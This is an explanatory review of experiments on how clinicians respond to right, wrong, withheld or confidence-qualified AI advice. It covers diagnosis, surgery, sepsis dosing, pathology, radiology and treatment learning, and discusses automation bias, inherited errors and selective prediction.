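STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues, who showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations, with mock AI overlays suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (61%) and 77% of the right ones, so whether an overlay was right made only a modest difference. In an operation, unlike with a still frame, a surgeon could move the tissue and look again before cutting.

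### Errors the clinician would have made anyway

When a clinician's answer matches wrong advice, the advice may not be the cause. A misleading case can lead the software and the clinician to the same error independently.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses for every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, which the researchers chose at random. The researchers did not plant any errors, because the assistant's own suggestions were wrong often enough to study.

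When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, the diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Without the hidden condition, a reader might have attributed all 29 matches to the assistant. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate by 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the true effect could be nil or very large.

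Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This percentage helps determine whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and direct sequencing needs at least 25%. The experts judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a working AI model that was highly accurate on only about half of them.

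In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line crossed to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so the rate must have been higher among the judgments that wrong advice could have overturned. But no group repeated the task without the AI, and some experts whose first estimate was close to 25% would have crossed the line on a second look anyway.

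In another 29 estimates, correct advice fixed an expert's mistake. So when experts followed the AI across the line, more of their changes were harmful than helpful. The AI still reduced the average error, which fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while moving some to the wrong side of the line that determines a patient's care.

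### Language models and trained doctors

Large language models can state a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, so developers and hospitals often propose teaching clinicians to question them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in 2026 by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course that included instruction on evaluating AI output critically.

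Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The others could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to look at the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did.

The doctors given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on a scale covering their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. Those given altered advice scored 73.3%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unmodified advice and 76.1% with altered advice.

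Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average loss. But the comparison is again with good advice rather than no advice. The trial also had no untrained doctors, as Sánchez notes. The 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped.

### Doses that looked dangerous

Doctors resisted wrong advice much better in an experiment on sepsis. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). The team included Komorowski and Faisal, two of the AI Clinician's developers.

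Each doctor saw six patients. For each one, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, read a recommendation that the researchers had invented, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. One kind of unsafe advice was a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

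The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, but that figure includes doctors who let the dose through and asked for senior help, on the assumption that the senior colleague would have refused it.

The recommendations still influenced what the doctors prescribed. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. (For scale, the VASSPR trial's early strategy adds vasopressin at 0.1.) The fraction of the way that doctors moved from their first dose toward the recommended one did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. So a doctor's willingness to block a dangerous dose doesn't fully measure how much the advice influenced them.

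In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

The intensive care doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe doses, while the surgeons accepted 61% of the wrong overlays. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the dosing errors were easier for an expert to see, because an intensive care doctor can quickly compare an extreme dose with the usual range. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop bad advice.

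### Experience, time pressure and explanations

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong advice, though how much varies. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell slightly with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience.

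The sharpest contrast comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". For every case, half of the residents saw an estimate that fitted the findings and half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Advanced residents chose correctly about 90% of the time with either kind of estimate.

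The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The median was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones among advanced residents, and 4 and 3 among early-stage residents. Early-stage residents barely noticed errors that were obvious to advanced residents, so judging how obvious a mistake is requires knowing who will read it. The advanced residents had also completed a breast imaging rotation, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that training from that of their extra years in medicine.

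Among the intensive care doctors, seniority made less difference to whether they stopped unsafe doses. Junior doctors stopped 79% and senior doctors 83%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. A hospital would lose that protection if it gave such a tool to junior doctors working at night with nobody to ask.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But the mean error in those overturned estimates was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The pathologists also moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time. Nineteen cases per condition is a small sample, and a countdown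 is different from a long list of waiting patients. Festor and colleagues' doctors had no time limit, so their 83% may be too high for a busy night.

Explanations have helped less than hoped. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, the AI's recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had influenced it most. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed 37% more fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but no significant increase in fixations on the explanations. The doctors also didn't look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. They apparently compared the dose with their own judgment and did not investigate why the AI was wrong.

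In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues examined explanations using deliberately biased models. Festor and colleagues report that in earlier experiments of this type, explanations did not help physicians identify biased models. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that this tendency could explain much of the pattern across studies. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. No experiment has yet tested Sánchez's suggestion directly.

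### Weighing right advice against wrong advice

Wrong advice can do a lot of damage in each case and still be worth tolerating if right advice is common enough. Call the gain in accuracy from right advice b, the loss from wrong advice h, and the share of advice that is wrong e. Advice improves accuracy overall when (1 − e) × b is greater than e × h, which means that e must be below

b / (b + h)

In the opening example, b is 15 points and h is 20, so the limit is 15/35, or 43%. The consultation experiment shows that this is not far-fetched. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 36% of the consultations where doctors could see it, yet the doctors did better with it. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. (The comparison favours the assistant somewhat, because the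 doctors working without it could not look anything up. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

A doctor who can list three diagnoses can add the assistant's suggestion without giving up another. A surgeon deciding whether to amputate a leg must choose one option, so accuracy on the first diagnosis is the closer comparison. The gain on that measure was 9 points, with a confidence interval from −1 to 20.

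The benefit also depended on how hard the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this as a lead for later research because they measured difficulty by how unaided doctors had done, so accuracy could not improve on a case that every unaided doctor got right.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for irreversible decisions. Suppose right advice mostly spares patients an unnecessary scan, while wrong advice leads surgeons to remove legs they could have saved. If each error caused by wrong advice counts ten times as much, h becomes 200 and the limit falls from 43% to 7%. An assistant that is wrong in 10% of cases would then do more harm than good, although it would still raise the percentage of correct decisions.

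Clinicians also lose accuracy when they reject good advice. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find that people override advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most.

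Telling clinicians to be more suspicious could therefore replace one error with another. If 1% of an assistant's doses were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in Festor and colleagues' simulation, then in every 1,000 doses they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Some of those 287 refusals would be reasonable, because a doctor can prefer one safe dose to another. But a high refusal rate is little evidence that doctors can tell good advice from bad. To measure that, researchers need to know which advice was bad and how often doctors refused each kind.

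### Advice that nobody can mark right or wrong

For many treatment decisions, nobody knows the correct answer. Festor and colleagues could not use the correct dose for each patient as the standard, so they called a dose unsafe if it was extreme, and had intensive care specialists confirm that the scenarios were credible. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used invented patients, who had no biopsies, so two radiologists agreed on the right answers. Both experiments therefore counted advice as wrong when it contradicted expert opinion.

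That is reasonable for a dose that almost any specialist would refuse, but not for advice that departs moderately from common practice. Developers build treatment recommenders hoping to improve on what doctors already do, so some of the best advice may look wrong to experts. Festor and colleagues recognise that an unusual dose could be better for some patients. An experiment that uses expert opinion as its answer key would score a doctor who followed such good but unusual advice as biased, and one who rejected it as vigilant.

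Researchers could instead use real patients whose outcomes are known. They could show doctors the record of someone who woke two weeks after a cardiac arrest, add a forecast of no recovery, and ask whether to continue life support. This would be a fair test of whether doctors can resist false pessimism, except that the problem of selective labels arises again. The records could come only from patients whose own doctors had kept treating them, usually because their chances looked better. Doctors might resist a pessimistic forecast for these patients but accept the same forecast for patients whose chances are in real doubt.

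Researchers can measure how much advice changes decisions even when they don't know the correct decision. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, doctors changed their prescription after seeing the recommendation in 105 of 228 cases. Except where the advice was extreme, nobody can tell whether those changes would have helped the patient.

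## Whether clinicians notice bad advice from their patients' outcomes

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice mostly measure a clinician's immediate reaction. In a hospital, a doctor who follows bad advice also sees what happens to the patients. If doctors could recognize bad advice from those outcomes, they would learn to overrule it, and a poor assistant would do less harm over time. Researchers have seldom tested this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only 6 of which told participants how their decisions had turned out.

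People can learn to distrust an adviser if someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a large language model that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the model used the last discussion to argue for the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Students who had seen the correct answers to the first four questions they discussed changed their minds 67% of the time if the model had been right about all four, and 21% if it had been wrong about all four. Among students who had not seen the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

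Learning was incomplete even with the correct answers. In another experiment, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, and a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students.

Clinicians rarely get clear feedback about treatment. They aren't told which treatment was correct, and they see an outcome only for the one the patient received.

### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

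Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors can learn from outcomes of this kind. They ran two online experiments with 223 doctors, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, using a drug. The doctors were told that the drug had not yet been proven effective.

The doctors were told that an AI system had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. They knew nothing else about the patients. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The drug actually had the same effect in both groups.

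| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, labelled high | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, labelled low | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled high | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, labelled low | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In experiment 1, the drug worked, but the average doctor withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients the AI had labelled low. Half of those 13 stayed ill but would have recovered with the drug. After seeing all 60 patients, the doctors rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, where 3 was neutral.

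The drug had no effect in experiment 2, yet the doctors rated it almost the same as in experiment 1, where it was very useful. Recovery among treated patients was 70% in both experiments, so the doctors could detect the difference only by looking at untreated patients. They seem to have judged the drug by its label and by how treated patients fared, and to have made little use of the untreated patients' results.

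Some of the doctors may have understood the effectiveness scale differently from Vinas and colleagues, who subtract the recovery rate without the drug from the rate with it. Their method gives 50 in experiment 1 and 0 in experiment 2. A doctor who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover would answer 70 in both. That could explain the ratings for patients labelled high, but not the lower ratings for patients labelled low, who recovered just as often when treated.

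### The evidence each doctor had

Multiplying the average treatment rates by the recovery rates shows roughly what a typical doctor saw.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, labelled high | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Experiment 1, labelled low | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Experiment 2, labelled high | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Experiment 2, labelled low | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

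In experiment 1, a doctor judging the drug in patients labelled high had 27 treated patients to compare with only 3 untreated ones. At a true recovery rate of 20%, about half of these doctors would see none of the three recover and most of the others would see one, so the recovery rate without the drug would usually look like 0% or 33%. The 13 untreated patients labelled low could help only if the doctor assumed that both groups recover equally often without the drug.

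Testing the label requires comparing treated patients in the two groups. In experiment 1, 19 of 27 recovered in one group and 12 of 17 in the other, about 70% in each. With so few patients, the true difference could still be as large as about 28 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the doctors' two ratings. Vinas and colleagues say that the doctors had the information they needed to see that the label was wrong, but in experiment 1 that information was too weak to overturn a label that a doctor already had reason to trust.

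The evidence in experiment 2 was stronger. Across both groups, 24 of 34 treated patients and 18 of 26 untreated patients recovered. These figures are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one of more than about 25 percentage points. The doctors should have at least doubted that the drug worked.

They could learn this much only because they sometimes went against the label. A doctor in experiment 1 who always followed it would treat every patient labelled high and no patient labelled low. Of the 30 patients with each label, 21 of those labelled high would recover and 6 of those labelled low, which would make the AI look excellent. But the results would be the same if the drug worked only in patients labelled high, or if it did nothing and those patients recovered more often anyway. Following the advice causes this failure of overlap, because it leaves no treated and untreated patients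 with the same label to compare. Treating thousands more patients in the same way would not help.

The doctors in experiment 1 only partly followed the label, but that was enough to make it look better than it was. About two-thirds of patients labelled high recovered, compared with about half of those labelled low, because the doctors gave the drug to more of the patients labelled high. The feedback is even more misleading when a forecast leads doctors to end life support, because ending it makes the forecast come true.

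### Why a useless treatment seems to work

When most patients would recover anyway and a doctor treats most of them, many will recover after treatment even if it does nothing. The doctor can then wrongly believe that the treatment works, which psychologists call a causal illusion. *Illusions of causality* (2015), a review by Matute, Blanco and colleagues, reports that people overrate a useless treatment more when 75% of patients get it than when 25% do, especially if recovery is common. More experience may not correct the mistake. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (2019) reports that the illusion remains after extensive training.

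Doctors who gave the useless drug more often also rated it higher. The correlation was 0.57 for patients labelled low and 0.23 for those labelled high. These correlations alone do not show that treating more patients strengthened the doctors' belief in the drug, because doctors who already believed in it would also have used it more.

An earlier study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), provides better evidence on this point. It gave 269 internet users and psychology students a similar task that did not mention AI. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that their budget for the drug was tight and told the rest that it was ample, although everyone could afford to treat all 60 patients. Those told it was tight treated fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive and rated the drug lower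 for them, whether or not it worked. Similarly, *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (2014) found that people who knew a medicine had side effects used it less and overestimated its effectiveness less.

The budget study also shows that a lack of comparisons cannot be the whole explanation. When the drug worked and the budget was ample, participants treated the two groups at similar rates, so they had plenty of treated patients in both to compare. They still rated the drug lower for patients labelled less sensitive. The label apparently influenced how they interpreted the outcomes as well as which outcomes they saw.

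Doctors tend to overlook how untreated patients fare, which is another reason for an AI clinical assistant to report outcomes for similar patients both with and without the treatment.

### Whether the doctors were right to defer

Vinas and colleagues offer another interpretation of their results. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and their training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and the researchers think participants probably assumed that someone had. A doctor might sensibly give a validated system more weight than their own observations of 60 patients.

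This is a good defence of the doctors in experiment 1, where their own evidence against the label was weak. It is less convincing for experiment 2, because the doctors were warned in the instructions that the drug was unproven, and the outcomes showed no sign that it worked. But calling some patients "highly sensitive" to a drug implies that it works for somebody, so the doctors in experiment 2 may also have been trusting the AI rather than misreading the outcomes.

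The experiments have other limits. Vinas and colleagues recruited the doctors through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on them to report their profession truthfully. In practice, doctors can examine patients, read their histories and choose among more than two options. No group saw the same labels from a human source, so the results do not show that doctors trust AI more than a colleague or a guideline.

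In other ways, the task made learning easier than it is in a hospital. Each outcome appeared immediately, and there were no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. The drug's effect was either very large or zero, while many real effects are small. Even if surgery were assigned at random, a surgeon would need about 350 severe cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point benefit in the earlier surgical example, so few surgeons could learn of it from their own patients, however carefully they kept track.

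### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Clinicians who do not notice a systematic error may also start making it themselves. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked students and internet users to judge whether pictures of fictitious tissue showed more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each picture. It was right about most of them but always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which people working alone could classify easily.

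In the last of their three experiments, participants who started with the AI misclassified 37% of these samples, and still misclassified 33% after the researchers switched it off. Participants who started alone misclassified only 7%, but their error rate also rose to 37% once they had the AI, so practising first did not protect them. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's suggestions.

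The experiment also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which there was no right answer. Participants who had already worked with the AI classified 3.7 out of 5 of these in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for those who had not. This suggests that the participants who had worked with the AI had learned a faulty rule from it and were not merely slow to start looking carefully again.

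*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025), by Vicente, Matute and colleagues, found the effect again in a task presented as medical training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), by Vicente and Matute, also found it. Its third experiment had 243 participants. After the AI was switched off, those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the critical samples, compared with 6% among those who had never used it.

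Other participants in the 2026 experiment first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning made little difference while the AI was on. Participants who read it misclassified 32% of the critical samples, compared with 35% without the warning. Once the AI was off, their error rate was 15%, compared with 24% without the warning. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over, but this last difference was not statistically significant. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence that the warning helps, since participants who read it made significantly fewer errors overall.

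Matute co-wrote all of these studies of inherited errors, and they use much the same task with people who are not clinicians. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions about a kidney condition in children. This is closer to practice, but we can't tell from a single case study how common the problem is.

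If clinicians inherited an assistant's errors, its bad advice would be harder to detect. A hospital that switched the assistant off for a month and found its doctors making much the same decisions might conclude that the assistant had little influence, even though the doctors had learned its mistakes. Deferring difficult cases to clinicians would also offer less protection, because they might apply the same faulty rule as the assistant.

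## Experiments in which the AI shows doubt, withholds its answer or speaks second

Selective prediction hides the AI's answers that are probably wrong, so clinicians cannot follow them or pick up bad habits from them. Researchers usually test it by collecting answers from the AI and from clinicians working alone on the same cases. They then count the AI's answer where it would have given one and the clinician's answer where the AI would have abstained, as in the earlier table of 100 diagnostic cases. This calculation assumes that clinicians who are told the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would without an AI.

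In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

### "The model defers to you"

Each clinician treated nine written cases from a set of 45, all based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. In this condition, the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. It has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three or none, so each case required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine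 which causes were present.

The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, an AI model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning the cause was probably present. Three of the six cases included at least one score that was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced only those scores that were likely to mislead. These clinicians could not continue until they had picked the correct meaning of the message from three options. It meant that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

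Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. A real assistant could not do this, because it has no known diagnoses to check its scores against. The design let them study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how well a system chooses when to abstain. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, and about one in ten of the hidden scores was correct, to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers decisions about those 28 scores.

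| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows do not combine exactly.)

Withholding the scores removed the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Among patients who had pneumonia, clinicians who saw only the deferral message missed about as many treatments as clinicians who saw a score wrongly indicating that pneumonia was unlikely.

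The difference in overall accuracy, 55% versus 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in this condition. If so, withholding scores could harm patients even when it barely changes overall accuracy.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the preregistered main outcome was accuracy of diagnosis, not treatment. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the misleading scores and 62% when the AI withheld them. When the AI withheld its scores, clinicians missed more diagnoses than when they worked alone (46% versus 39%) and made fewer false ones (21% versus 28%), though neither difference was statistically significant. The pattern suggests that withholding the scores made clinicians less likely to diagnose illness, without making them much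 worse at telling who was ill.

The cases without AI also always came first, and no group did all nine cases without it. Fatigue or practice could therefore explain part of the change from the baseline, but this does not affect the comparison between the two groups that used the AI.

For the 107 scores that were mostly right, clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every score and 83% when the AI withheld the misleading ones (selective prediction). Weighting the results for each type of score by the number of scores gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective prediction. Withholding misleading scores is still better than showing them on this measure, provided that somebody can identify them.

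### How clinicians read a missing score

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have judged a cause more likely because it came to mind easily (availability bias). A clinician who sees a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia might treat the heart failure and think less about pneumonia.

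Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. This might mean that people learn to interpret abstention correctly, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. The survey asked about any "clinical decision support tool", which some participants may have taken to include simple alerts. Longer medical training did not seem to reduce the increase, since missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

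If clinicians take a missing score as a sign that what it measures is absent, the effect on treatment will depend on what the assistant normally reports. A surgeon who gets no estimate of the risk of amputation might assume the risk is low. A doctor who gets no estimate of a comatose patient's chance of recovery might assume there is no chance. Jabbour and colleagues tested neither situation, and the effect could differ where clinicians are more familiar with the assistant.

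A hospital could test whether abstention is neutral without knowing which treatment is right. Whenever the assistant would abstain, the hospital could randomly show clinicians either the deferral message or the patient record with no AI, then compare the treatment rates. If half of the patients in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had needed treatment, the treatment rate would have fallen from about 55% without AI to 50% with the message. The hospital would learn that the message discouraged treatment, but it would need other evidence to find out whether patients were worse off.

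### When the AI has only one answer to withhold

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which a deferral message improved decisions. The researchers asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI was too uncertain to classify, chosen so that its best guess was right for half of them.

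For each photograph, participants learned that the AI had deferred, saw its guess, got both pieces of information or neither. The table shows how often they were right. The two approximate figures are calculated from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told that the AI deferred** | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| **Told that the AI deferred** | 61.9% | about 59% |

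Bondi and colleagues think that people who knew the AI had deferred expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained, but they did not become more accurate. The wildlife AI had only one answer to give, so nothing else on the screen could distract people when it deferred, whereas the clinicians could still see scores for other diseases. The participants and tasks were also very different, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact results to hold elsewhere.

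Their experiment also bears on whether an assistant that defers should pass on its best guess. When participants saw only the guess, a wrong one lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points compared with having no information from the AI, while a right one raised it by 5.1. People and the AI tended to find the same photographs hard. Without seeing the guess, participants agreed with the AI on 70% of the photographs it classified correctly but only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong guess could change a larger share of their answers than a right one.

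An assistant that is too uncertain to recommend a treatment may therefore do better to give the clinician the relevant facts without a tentative recommendation. The reply about the comatose patient on day four did this by listing the test results and saying what was missing. But the wildlife experiment tested guesses and not summaries of facts, so it supports leaving out the guess more directly than it supports including the facts.

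### Simulations of suppression

Hiding an AI's advice can also deprive clinicians of good advice. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated suppression with records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. They note that an earlier study by Wang and colleagues on suppression had not measured how well clinicians and the AI performed together.

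In one task, an AI model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care. A second program, the auditor, hid the answers it rated as likely to be wrong or uncertain. The simulated clinicians started with the urgency rating that real staff had given each patient, and changed it only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. They always accepted such a warning if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had many chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and otherwise accepted it 20% of the time.

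The table shows how often each arrangement gave a higher risk to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. The second task was to predict who would return to the emergency department within 30 days of discharge. Both rows use the Nashville data, and the ranges cover three versions of the auditor.

| | Staff alone | AI alone | Together, all advice shown | Together, some advice hidden |
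|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 77% | 87% | 80% | 77% to 78% |
| Return within 30 days | 91% | 81% | 81% | 91% |

Hiding some of the AI's advice removed most of the benefit where the AI was more accurate than the staff, but prevented it from making their decisions worse where the staff were more accurate. A hospital therefore has to know which is more accurate before it decides whether to hide advice. It can estimate this for an outcome such as a return visit, but not for a choice of treatment.

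Even recorded outcomes can mislead. Brown and colleagues point out that a patient whom staff rate as urgent may never need intensive care because doctors act quickly. The correct rating then looks like a false alarm in the records.

The researchers also examined whether hiding advice was fair to different groups of patients. An auditor might learn that the AI is less reliable for one group and hide most of its advice about that group, so that other patients get most of the benefit. They compared rates of correct warnings and false alarms by race, age and sex. With the realistic AI model, hiding some advice was often fairer than showing all of it. But when the staff were more accurate than the AI, hiding advice was not clearly fairer than leaving the staff to decide alone, and some versions were less fair.

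These results assume that clinicians behave as if a hidden prediction had never existed, which Jabbour and colleagues called into question. Suppose an assistant abstains for 10% of patients in one group and 30% in another, and each abstention raises the chance of a missed treatment by 11 percentage points. Of every 100 patients who need treatment, clinicians would miss about one extra patient in the first group and three in the second. A simulation in which abstention has no effect on clinicians would not show this difference.

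### Showing how sure the AI is

An assistant can also show its confidence alongside its answer. This is less useful if the stated confidence is too high or too low, but people may learn to correct for the error. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether they do with 200 members of the public, who each judged 50 answers from an AI.

Participants briefly saw a cloud of moving coloured dots. The AI stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether it was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence figure could help them judge the AI's answer. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each judgement whether they had been correct. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI, assigned at random.

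| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's confidence when it was consistently too high or too low, but had much more trouble when higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. In the group shown this reversed confidence, 44% of people were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

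Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the participant believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its stated confidence. After each trial, the participant compares v with g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. General trust then changes by a fraction of g − v, and w changes by a fraction of (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)).

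At the start, the average participant had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so they took a stated confidence of 90% to mean an 89% chance that the AI was right. If the AI was then wrong, g − v was −0.89. With the average learning rates of the group with the overconfident AI, that one mistake would lower the participant's estimate to about 82% the next time the AI stated 90% confidence.

This kind of learning may not be possible for treatment advice. The patient's outcome does not reveal whether the advice was right, so the clinician has no value of g to learn from. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the correct answer comes late or never.

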